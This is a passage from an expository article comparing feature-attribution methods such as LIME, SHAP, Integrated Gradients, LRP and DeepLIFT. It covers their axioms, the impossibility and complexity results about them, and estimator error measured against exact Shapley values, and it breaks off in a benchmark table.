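# Comparing feature-attribution methods: accuracy, computation time and the missing ground truth

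## What attribution methods compute and why importance has no single true value

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model takes in features, such as a patient's symptoms, the words of a document or the pixels of an image, and outputs a number, such as the probability of flu. An attribution method gives each feature a score that is positive if the feature raised the output, negative if it lowered it, and near zero if it had little effect. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a flu prediction in which sneezing and headache count in favour and the absence of fatigue counts against. A doctor can compare this explanation with medical knowledge before acting on the prediction.

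Dozens of methods produce such lists, and the lists often differ for the same prediction. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) points out that real image classifiers have no ground truth, meaning a known correct attribution, against which to score the methods. More data would not supply one. Methods give different results even for a one-line function, because "importance" can mean several things and different methods compute different ones.

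### Features, baselines and the value function

A local feature attribution for a model f at an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is a list φ = (φ₁, …, φₙ), where φᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to the output f(x). It is called local because it applies to a single input, whereas global importance covers a whole dataset.

For a linear model, f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, the contribution of xᵢ can be calculated as βᵢxᵢ, but this implicitly compares the input with the case xᵢ = 0, so the result depends on what zero means. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a model that uses height, weight and gender. If men are coded as 0, gender gets an attribution of 0 for a male subject. If men are coded as 1, and the coefficients change so that every output stays the same, gender gets −10, even though the person and the prediction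 are identical.

A baseline is the value or set of values that stands in for an absent feature, such as zero, a black image, the average of the data or a sample of real records. Most models cannot run on an input with gaps, so a method that removes features also needs a value function v(S), a rule for what the model outputs when only the features in a set S are present. One such rule fills the gaps from a single baseline. A marginal value function fills them with values from many real records, regardless of the present features, and averages the outputs. A conditional value function averages only over values that fit the present features. For example, if weight is present and body mass index is absent, the conditional rule uses only indices that are plausible for someone of that weight, while the marginal rule may pair a very heavy person with a very low index. That pairing is an out-of-distribution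 input, meaning it is unlike the data the model learned from, so the model's output for it may mean little.

Many attribution methods work by removing features. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 such methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they explain, and how they condense the results into one number per feature.

### The main families of methods

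Leave-one-out removal is the simplest method. It sets xᵢ to its baseline value, leaves the other features unchanged and records the drop in output, φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ at baseline). *Algorithm Descriptions*, part of the documentation for the widely used attribution library Captum, calls this feature ablation, and calls the variant that covers a rectangle of an image occlusion. The result depends on how much is removed at once. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of several sizes in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, and only the larger squares singled out the main subject.

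LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, removes random combinations of features and runs the model on each altered input. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to altered inputs close to the original input x. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. For images, the features are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, which LIME greys out. The user chooses the distance measure, how quickly the weight falls with distance, and how many features the linear model may keep. Each choice can change the result.

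Shapley methods come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to split the winnings of a team among its players. Here the features are the players and the value function gives the winnings. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the features in S. The first is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i if all n arrive in random order. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average effect over all orders of arrival, and the n values add up to the output with every feature present minus the output with none. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so beyond small models most methods have to estimate the sum. Lundberg and Lee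 (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the approach its best-known name, SHAP. They also showed that a regression like LIME's returns Shapley values under one particular weighting of the altered inputs, which is the basis of their KernelSHAP method.

Gradient times input does not require removing any features. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to one feature at the point x, and the method multiplies it by the feature's value: φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. On a linear model this gives exactly βᵢxᵢ. On a nonlinear model it applies the slope at x to the whole range between xᵢ and zero, where the true slope may be quite different.

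Integrated Gradients repairs that by taking slopes along the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it, for a baseline x′, as

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point inside the large brackets moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, and the integral is the average slope along that line. In practice, software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).

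Layer-by-layer rules pass credit backwards through a neural network. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced one such method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The output neuron starts with relevance equal to the prediction, f(x). Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, typically in proportion to how much each one fed in, and the total is supposed to stay the same from layer to layer. Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints of this kind and acknowledge that several different solutions can satisfy them, some without a sensible meaning. One of their counterexamples preserves the total but gives every pixel's relevance the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel could count as evidence against it.

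DeepLIFT (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*) also works backwards but tracks differences from a reference input, which serves as the baseline. Its basic rule divides the change in a neuron's output by the change in its input, both relative to the reference, whereas a gradient uses the neuron's slope at its current value. A neuron can therefore still carry credit when that slope is zero.

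The families need different kinds of access. Leave-one-out removal, LIME and KernelSHAP are model-agnostic. They run the model on chosen inputs and read the outputs, so they work on any model, including one behind a company's interface. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP are model-specific, since the first two need gradients and the others need the layers as well. Methods with different access can still aim at the same numbers. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from outputs alone, while TreeSHAP reads the branches of a decision-tree model and, with a marginal value function, computes them exactly.

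### A function with nothing hidden

Take a model with three features,

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 0.6(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂) + 0.3x₃,

at the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero for every feature. The output is 0.9 at the input and 0 at the baseline. The first term behaves like two smoke detectors wired to one siren: it reaches 0.6 as soon as either x₁ or x₂ is 1, and the second detector adds nothing. The third feature adds 0.3 whatever the others do.

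Leave-one-out removal gives (0, 0, 0.3). Setting either x₁ or x₂ to zero changes nothing, because the other keeps the first term at 0.6. Gradient times input gives the same scores. For example, the slope with respect to x₁ is 0.6(1 − x₂), which is zero when x₂ = 1.

What x₁ adds to the output depends only on whether it comes before or after x₂. It comes first in half of all orders and raises the output by 0.6. In the other half it adds nothing, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. By symmetry x₂ also gets 0.3, and x₃ gets 0.3 because it adds that amount in every order. Integrated Gradients gives the same result by a different calculation. On the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the slope for x₁ falls steadily from 0.6 to 0, so its average is 0.3.

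One could also start from the baseline and add each feature alone, which gives (0.6, 0.6, 0.3).

| Quantity | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop when the feature alone is absent (leave-one-out) | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Slope at the input times the feature's value (gradient times input) | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average effect over all orders of arrival (Shapley) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
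| Average slope from baseline to input (Integrated Gradients) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Rise when the feature alone is present | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Every figure in the table is calculated correctly from a fully known function. Leave-one-out removal measures a feature's effect when it is added last, adding it alone measures its effect when it is added first, and the Shapley value averages its effect over every position. The zeros are useful for deciding which of two smoke detectors to unplug for repair, since unplugging either one alone has no effect, but they make no sense as shares of credit for the siren, because unplugging both lowers the output by 0.6. Ruling out the rows that don't add up to 0.9, as many researchers would, assumes that attribution means dividing up a total.

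LIME can give values between those in the rows, depending on a software setting that defines how close a combination of features is to the input. Suppose LIME uses all eight on-off combinations and divides a combination's weight by four for each feature removed. The best-fitting linear model then has coefficients (0.12, 0.12, 0.3). With equal weights the coefficients are (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), and they approach (0, 0, 0.3) as the weight concentrates on combinations close to the input.

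The attributions from layer-by-layer rules depend on how a network computes the function. Suppose the network replaces x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ with 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), which has the same value whenever each feature is 0 or 1. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network of this form to show that removal and gradients both miss a signal that has levelled off. With this replacement, DeepLIFT's basic rule gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.3). The LRP rule that Ancona and colleagues analyse gives (0, 0, 0.3) and assigns the remaining 0.6 to the network's constant term, which belongs to no feature.

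Shapley values and Integrated Gradients happen to agree here, but they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller number along the whole line from the baseline to the input, while Shapley values assign one half to each feature. Although Integrated Gradients is their own method, they call preferring either result "somewhat subjective".

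Changing the baseline can also change the attributions. If the baseline is (1, 0, 0) instead of zero, the three-feature model starts from an output of 0.6, and both Shapley values and Integrated Gradients become (0, 0, 0.3). In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through a similar case with the product x₁x₂ and conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method". In their view, a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share choices such as the baseline and value function. That seems right for the table above, where the rows differ even though the model is the same.

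### Three questions that comparisons confuse

When a study reports that one method is more accurate than another, it may be answering any of three questions.

*Does the method compute its own target accurately?* This question has a true answer once someone has stated the target. A program that estimates Shapley values for the three-feature model from a single random order will return either (0.6, 0, 0.3) or (0, 0.6, 0.3). Both are wrong by 0.3 on two features, and the error shrinks as the program averages over more orders. Chen and colleagues separate this kind of error from the choice of value function throughout their survey of 24 Shapley algorithms, and the distinction is also useful for other attribution methods.

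Which kind of Shapley value to estimate depends on what the explanation is for, so more computation cannot settle the choice. Chen and colleagues describe a model of mortality risk that does not take body mass index as an input. Marginal Shapley values give the index zero importance, but conditional Shapley values give it high importance because it is correlated with arm circumference and systolic blood pressure, which the model does use. An engineer looking for a fault in the model wants the marginal value, while an auditor who suspects that a model relies on a protected characteristic through its correlates may want the conditional one. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend both, for different purposes.

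A perfect attribution method may give high importance to features that don't drive the outcome in the world, because the model may rely on them. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was right on 94% of held-out examples, yet LIME gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, but it occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class, and the model had learned to rely on it. Anyone who marked the explanation down as implausible would have blamed LIME for a fault in the classifier.

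Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes what the model does, whether or not it looks plausible to people. Faithfulness and plausibility are hard to separate in an experiment. Sundararajan and colleagues report that none of the empirical tests they could think of distinguished faults in the method from faults in the model or side effects of altering the input, so they argue from axioms instead.

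The marginal value function simulates an intervention, but as Chen and colleagues stress, the intervention is on the numbers fed into the model. A large attribution for blood pressure means that the model's output depends on the recorded value. Medical evidence is needed to establish whether lowering the patient's blood pressure would cause the risk to fall.

Researchers bring six kinds of evidence to these questions. They prove that a method has some property for every model, or that no fast method can exist for a given target. When a model is small or has a convenient structure, they compute exact Shapley values and measure how far the estimates differ from them. They time the methods on stated hardware. They build data or models with important features they have planted, and check whether the methods find them. On real inputs, they remove the features that a method ranks highest and measure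 how the output changes. They also check how closely methods agree with one another and with human judgement.

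## What can be proved about attribution methods and their cost

A proof can settle how a method behaves on every model of a given kind, which no experiment can do. Most proofs about feature attribution start from axioms, meaning properties that researchers want a method to have whatever the model. Sarpong and Commey catalogue seventeen, several of which overlap. Five of them come up most often:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline (or minus the average output, if the baseline is a set of values).
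- Dummy: a feature that never changes the value function gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features that are interchangeable in the value function get equal scores.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Implementation invariance: two models with the same output for every input get the same attributions, however they compute that output.

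The three-feature model f = 0.6(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂) + 0.3x₃, evaluated at the input (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, distinguishes some attribution methods by the axioms they fail. Leave-one-out removal fails completeness because its scores add up to 0.3, while the output rose by 0.9. Adding the features in the fixed order x₁, x₂, x₃ and recording each rise gives (0.6, 0, 0.3), which is complete but breaks symmetry because x₁ and x₂ play the same role in the model and get different scores. Splitting the 0.9 equally satisfies completeness and symmetry but fails the dummy axiom, because a fourth input that the model never used would get 0.225.

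Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only the Shapley value satisfies the first four axioms for every value function. The example illustrates the argument. Multiplied out, the model is 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₁x₂ + 0.3x₃, and each term contributes only when all of its features are present. The dummy axiom gives features outside a term nothing from it, symmetry and completeness divide the term equally among the features inside it, and linearity adds up the shares. So x₁ gets 0.6 from the first term and −0.3 from the third, for a total of 0.3. Every value function can be written as a sum of terms like these, so the axioms determine each feature's attribution uniquely.

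Methods that work backwards through the layers can violate implementation invariance, which requires networks that compute the same function to get the same attributions. For inputs of zero or more, one network can compute min(1, 2x₁ + x₂) as 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x₁ − x₂), and another as 1 − max(0, max(0, 1 − 2x₁) − x₂). At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT's basic rule gives attributions of (2/3, 1/3) for the first network and (1/2, 1/2) for the second.

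### Why the axioms do not pick a winner

Integrated Gradients also satisfies versions of all five axioms on suitably smooth models and has its own uniqueness theorems, yet it disagrees with the Shapley value even on simple functions such as min(x₁, x₂). Both results can hold because the theorems cover different classes of method. Shapley's theorem is about functions of sets of features. Sarpong and Commey point out that the theorems for Integrated Gradients fix the class of method and the straight-line path in advance.

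The axioms also hold only relative to a value function and a baseline, and someone has to choose those. For a linear model the effect of the choice is easy to calculate. Whenever feature i arrives, it changes the output by βᵢ times the distance from its baseline value, so its Shapley value is

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ),

where μᵢ is the baseline value, or the feature's mean if the baseline is a set of records. This explains the model in which a man's gender got an attribution of 0 or −10 depending on how the data coded men. With a zero baseline, the first coding compares him with a man and the second with a woman. Both answers satisfy every axiom. Chen and colleagues show that a mean baseline removes the dependence on coding. If half the people in the data are men, the attribution is −5 either way. The price is a comparison with someone half male and half female, who appears nowhere in the data.

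The dummy axiom illustrates what "relative to a value function" means. Suppose a model's output is a person's standardised weight, and body mass index, which the model ignores, always has the same standardised value. Both are 1 for this person and 0 on average. A marginal value function gives weight an attribution of 1 and the index 0. Under a conditional value function, learning the index first raises the expected output from 0 to 1, because it reveals the weight, while learning it second adds nothing. The index therefore gets the average, 0.5, and so does weight. This conditional result violates the dummy axiom if the axiom requires zero for any feature the model ignores. It satisfies the axiom if only features that never change the value function must get zero, because the index does change it. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing the two readings. When the features are statistically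 independent, the marginal and conditional values coincide and the problem disappears.

Switching to conditional values does not always settle which of two correlated features matters more. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when the two features have equal effects, their ranking is as unstable with conditional values as with marginal ones. In simulations with such a pair, two versions of TreeSHAP reversed the ranking about half the time, regardless of how strong the correlation was. The simulations are weaker evidence than the proof because the software only approximates conditional values.

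### What a user can infer from an attribution

People usually read attributions to answer some other question about the model. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher credit score would raise the chance of approval, which is a question of algorithmic recourse. A radiologist may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the output at all. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail to do better than guessing on such questions.

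Their theorem fixes an input x, a feature j and a distance δ. The user has two hypotheses about how the output behaves as feature j moves within δ of its present value, for example that it rises or that it falls. The user sees only the attribution and may apply any decision rule to it. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Each counts at its worst over all the models that fit the hypothesis. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, and always giving the same answer scores 1 and 0, so guessing gives a total of 1. The theorem is that no rule based on a complete and linear method can exceed that total:

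specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

The result needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must put some weight on values of feature j outside the interval around x, as a black image or a training set normally does. Second, the model class must include functions that behave as either hypothesis requires near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

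An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the feature's value be 0, the baseline −1 and δ 0.2. Model A has slope 1 between −0.2 and 0.2, model B has slope −1 there, and both output 0 at the input. Outside the interval, each follows a straight line to an output of 0 at the baseline. By completeness, both models get the same attribution, f(0) − f(−1) = 0, even though A is rising at the input and B is falling. If both lines ended at −5 instead, both attributions would be 5. With more features, linearity allows the same construction one feature at a time. The attribution depends on the model's behaviour at the baseline, which in a rich class does not constrain its behaviour near x.

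SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy the theorem's two axioms, but the theorem shows that one cannot infer the model's local behaviour from their output. Surveys tend to paraphrase this result loosely. Sarpong and Commey, for instance, describe it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. For SHAP, the theorem covers only the marginal version, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional one.

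The theorem is about the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also give evidence that attributions can mislead for ordinary models. For the one-feature models axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and suitable baselines, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how the outputs changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the changes about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets.

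The recourse half of this experiment is weaker evidence against attribution methods than it looks, because its decision rule fails even for a linear model. The rule treats a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature raises the output. In a linear model the attribution is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is negative when βᵢ is positive and xᵢ is below average, even though raising the feature would raise the output. Dividing by xᵢ − μᵢ would recover the slope exactly. Applied work does use this rule, as Bilodeau and colleagues note, so the experiment fairly tests common practice. The theorem is stronger evidence because it covers every rule.

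It leaves some routes open. For linear models the inference works. For small enough changes, the plain gradient reliably separates features that affect the output from those that do not. For larger changes, a user can run the model repeatedly on nearby inputs, provided there is a known limit L on how steeply the output can change. If the question is whether the output ever moves by ε as one feature moves by up to δ, then testing n random points gives perfect specificity and a sensitivity of

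1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together, and is roughly 20,000 for ten such features.

A later result also covers gradients. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows the functions the model could be to a less complex set, where complexity means the ability to fit random labels. By this definition, gradients are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, and marginal SHAP values are uninformative when it could be a decision tree of any depth. The SHAP result holds because the values at a point depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with it, and a deep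 enough tree can fit any finite sample elsewhere using tiny leaves that avoid those points.

Both kinds of explanation become informative for simpler classes of model, SHAP for trees of limited depth and gradients for functions whose slopes are bounded and change slowly. These results do not contradict the success of gradients on tiny changes, because Günther and colleagues ask what an explanation reveals about the rest of the function. Their negative results assume that the user knows only the model's class. A developer could therefore make an explanation informative by also truthfully disclosing that the model is smooth or the tree is shallow.

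### Each method fits a simple function somewhere

The choice of region also matters when methods are compared with one another. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight methods, among them LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, all solve versions of one problem:

g* = argmin over g in G of the average of ℓ(f, g, x, ξ).

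Here G is a class of simple functions, usually linear ones, ξ is a random change to the input x, and ℓ measures how much g differs from f on the changed input. KernelSHAP switches features on and off and compares outputs, SmoothGrad adds random noise and compares slopes, and Integrated Gradients compares slopes along the line from the baseline to x. DeepLIFT does not fit this scheme.

This implies a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any function in G can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits f in one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least d in another. The proof is to find an input where the explanation's error is at least d and choose a neighbourhood that contains it.

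On the three-feature model, the attribution (0, 0, 0.3) correctly predicts the output after removing x₁ or x₂ alone, but overestimates it by 0.6 after removing both. The attribution (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) correctly predicts the output after removing both, but underestimates it by 0.3 after removing only one. No linear function can keep its error below 0.15 on every on-off combination. If f belongs to G, d is zero and a single explanation can be right everywhere.

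The theorem is modest, since the bad neighbourhood may contain inputs that nobody cares about. It matters in practice for testing, because which method does best can depend on how the test alters the features. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict countries' life expectancy, altered the features that each method ranked lowest, and measured how little the output changed. The on-off methods, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when they replaced those features with zero, but SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when they added noise instead.

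One recommendation is to use SmoothGrad and gradients for continuous data because, on a linear model, they return the coefficients βᵢ, while the other methods return βᵢxᵢ. This is a reason to prefer them only for a user who wants slopes, because someone dividing a prediction among the features wants the product.

### What access to the model buys

With 30 features, computing an exact Shapley value from model outputs alone requires evaluating about a billion combinations of features. A marginal value function with 100 background records needs 100 model runs for each combination. Chen and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, so an algorithm whose running time grew only polynomially with the number of features would also give polynomial-time algorithms for a large family of problems that have no known ones.

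Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove that, when the features are independent, computing all the Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's expected output, up to polynomial factors. Shapley values can therefore be computed in polynomial time for a given kind of model only if its expected output can be too, and vice versa. The expected output can be computed from the Shapley values because, by completeness, it equals f(x) minus their sum. To get the Shapley values from expected outputs, they compute the expected output under several altered sets of feature probabilities and solve a system of linear equations for the sums in the Shapley formula.

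Shapley values are easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees because these models' average predictions are easy to compute. For logistic regression, often considered a simple model, computing them is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem. The difficulty comes from the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. The score is linear, so an analyst who explains the score instead of the probability can compute each feature's marginal Shapley value as βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which takes one subtraction and one multiplication. This formula is called LinearSHAP in software.

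TreeSHAP needs more work but is also polynomial. A decision tree's output is a sum over its leaves, where each leaf contributes its value if the input meets every condition on the path to it and zero otherwise. By linearity, the algorithm can handle the leaves one at a time. For a given leaf and a single baseline record, let A be the set of features on the path for which only the input x meets the conditions, and B the set for which only the baseline does. The hybrid input reaches the leaf exactly when every feature in A is present and every feature in B is absent. (If neither value of some feature meets the conditions, no hybrid reaches the leaf.) With a features in A, b in B and a leaf value of w, the sum over all combinations collapses to two expressions:

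each feature in A gets w × (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!

each feature in B gets −w × a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!

The first factor after w is the probability that the feature arrives after the rest of A and before all of B, and so switches the leaf on. The second is the probability that a feature in B switches the leaf off.

A small tree can compute the first term of the running example. It tests x₁ and outputs 0.6 if x₁ = 1. Otherwise it tests x₂ and outputs 0.6 if x₂ = 1 and 0 if not. For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the first leaf has A = {x₁} and adds 0.6 to x₁'s score. The second leaf requires x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, so A = {x₂} and B = {x₁}, which adds 0.3 to x₂'s score and subtracts 0.3 from x₁'s. The third leaf outputs 0, so it changes neither score. Each feature's total is 0.3, as before, and the algorithm finds these totals without listing the combinations. The amount of computation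 grows with the size of the tree and the number of baseline records. For a forest whose output is a sum of trees, the scores from each tree can be added because of linearity. Because the values are exact, researchers also use them as a reference for testing estimators.

This version of the algorithm, interventional TreeSHAP, computes marginal values. Path-dependent TreeSHAP uses no baseline records. When it reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. Chen and colleagues classify the result as a biased estimate of conditional values.

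The bias can be large. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are both 1 in 40% of the training records, both 0 in another 40%, and differ in the remaining 20%, split evenly. For the input (0, 0) in the small tree above, the marginal and exact conditional values are both −0.18 for each feature. Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives −0.27 to x₁ and −0.09 to x₂. Because the tree tests x₁ first, the method accounts for the correlation when x₁ is known and x₂ is not, but not the other way round. Testing x₂ first would swap the scores without changing the function. Switching between the two settings in the software therefore changes the quantity being computed, and with the path-dependent setting the scores depend partly on the layout of the tree.

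Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing exact conditional Shapley values over a dataset is #P-hard, so no polynomial-time change to path-dependent TreeSHAP can make it exact unless widely held assumptions in complexity theory are false. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) gives results for specific model types. For linear regression, single trees and ensembles that add up their trees' outputs, marginal values over a dataset take polynomial time, but conditional values are NP-hard. For tree ensembles that output a class by voting, even the marginal values are hard, because a vote is not a sum and the values can't be computed for each tree separately and then added.

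Marzouk and colleagues prove that Shapley values for neural networks are hard to compute exactly, even with a single baseline, the simplest kind. Using the network's layers does not remove this difficulty, so fast model-specific methods for networks either approximate Shapley values or compute something else. Integrated Gradients computes something else. Each of its gradient calculations returns the slopes for all the features at once, so the number of calculations need not grow with the number of features. The hardness results apply to exact values for the worst network in a class, and they do not rule out close approximations by sampling for a particular network.

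## Measuring error against exact Shapley values

Accuracy has a precise meaning when all the methods being compared estimate the same quantity and that quantity can be computed exactly. Shapley estimators meet both conditions on small models and tree ensembles, once the value function is fixed. Exact values are usually unavailable with a conditional value function because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the true conditional averages are known only for very simple synthetic data. The benchmarks therefore use a baseline, a marginal value function or the model's own way of handling missing inputs.

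The usual score is the mean squared error (MSE) between an estimate φ̂ and the exact values φ:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ)².

For the three-feature model f = 0.6(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂) + 0.3x₃, the exact Shapley values are (0.3, 0.3, 0.3). An estimate from the single order x₁, x₂, x₃ gives (0.6, 0, 0.3). The errors are 0.3, −0.3 and 0, so the mean squared error is 0.06.

Over many repetitions, the expected squared error for a feature splits into two parts:

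expected squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the exact value, and variance measures the spread of the estimates around that average. An estimator that uses one random order has no bias, because the Shapley value is the average over all orders. The whole 0.06 is therefore variance, and averaging over m independent orders reduces it to 0.06/m.

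Software approximates the Integrated Gradients integral by summing over a fixed set of steps, so its error relative to that integral is pure bias. With 50 steps and the slope taken at the right-hand end of each, x₁'s attribution is 0.6 × (1 − 0.51) = 0.294, while the exact integral is 0.3. Every run returns 0.294, so averaging repeated runs does not reduce the error, but using more steps does, since the error here is 0.3 divided by the number of steps. Taking the slope at the middle of each step removes the error, because this slope decreases linearly.

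A user can detect the Integrated Gradients error without knowing the exact values, because the scores add up to 0.888 instead of 0.9. The same check cannot detect the error from using a single random order, because those scores always add up to 0.9.

### How the estimators work

Permutation sampling adds the features one at a time in a random order and credits each change in the model's output to the feature just added. It then averages these credits over many orders. Each order of n features takes n − 1 new model runs, because the outputs with no features and with all features are the same for every order.

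A variant called IME draws separate orders for each feature. It needs about twice as many runs, because it cannot reuse one feature's outputs for the next. But it allows adaptive sampling, which uses more of the runs on features whose contributions vary most. In the example, x₃ adds 0.3 in every order, so an adaptive sampler would soon stop sampling it.

Multilinear sampling picks a probability q between 0 and 1, includes each of the other features with that probability, and records how much the feature of interest adds. For x₁ the expected addition is 0.6(1 − q), and averaging over q gives 0.3. Integrated Gradients averages the same expression for this model.

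KernelSHAP looks for the additive function u(S), a constant plus one score for each feature in S, that best fits the value function v(S). It draws sets of features at random, runs the model on each, and solves a weighted least-squares problem in which a set S has the weight

W(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight favours very small and very large sets. With ten features, a set of one gets 70 times the weight of a set of five. The empty and full sets would get infinite weight, so KernelSHAP makes u match v exactly on those two, which forces the scores to add up to the right total. If the regression includes every set, its solution is the exact Shapley values.

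With few sampled sets, KernelSHAP can go wrong in the same way as permutation sampling. If it draws only {x₁} and {x₃} in the example, the outputs are 0.6 and 0.3. The attributions must sum to 0.9, so the fit is (0.6, 0, 0.3).

Paired sampling, also called antithetic sampling, reduces this error by evaluating each set together with its complement. The complement of {x₁} is {x₂, x₃}, which has an output of 0.9. Feature x₁ appears to add 0.6 based on {x₁} alone and 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 based on the complement, so the regression estimate is halfway between, at 0.3. The pair {x₃} and {x₁, x₂} gives 0.3 for x₃, which leaves 0.3 for x₂, and all three values are exact. The equivalent in permutation sampling is to follow each order with its reverse. The order x₃, x₂, x₁ gives (0, 0.6, 0.3), and its average with (0.6, 0, 0.3) is again exact.

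Pairing each order with its reverse eliminates the error here because the model's only interaction is between two features, and reversing the order moves the credit for it from one to the other. Three-way interactions leave some error. For the product x₁x₂x₃, the last feature added gets all the credit, so a pair of opposite orders gives (0.5, 0, 0.5) where the exact answer is one third each. The MSE is 0.056, half of what two independent orders would give on average.

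*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) introduced pairing for KernelSHAP and tested a provably unbiased version of the method. On a model of census income, the errors of both the original and the unbiased version were mostly variance. The original had much lower variance, so it converged faster despite its weaker guarantee. Pairing helped both versions. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on paired sampling, later proved that pairing benefits KernelSHAP.

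### Error against budget

Researchers usually plot mean squared error against the evaluation budget, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. Independent random sampling gives a straight line, with the error falling to a tenth when the budget grows tenfold. The curves for different estimators often cross, so the most accurate estimator can depend on the budget.

Chen and colleagues published an early broad comparison of this kind in 2022. They trained models of 100 trees with XGBoost, a popular tree-ensemble library, on three datasets: the progress of diabetes (10 features), five-year mortality in a US health survey (79) and the number of comments on blog posts (280). For each they explained one prediction against a single baseline, took the exact values from interventional TreeSHAP, and ran every estimator 100 times at each budget. Adding up their bias and variance figures for a budget of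 10,000 feature sets gives these errors:

| Estimator | Diabetes (10) | Mortality (79) | Blog (280) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 1.15 | 0.0162 | 2,705 |
| Permutation sampling, paired | 1.09 | 0.0028 | 890 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.79 | 0.0174 | 10,718 |
| KernelSHAP, paired | 0.60 | 0.0021 | 831 |
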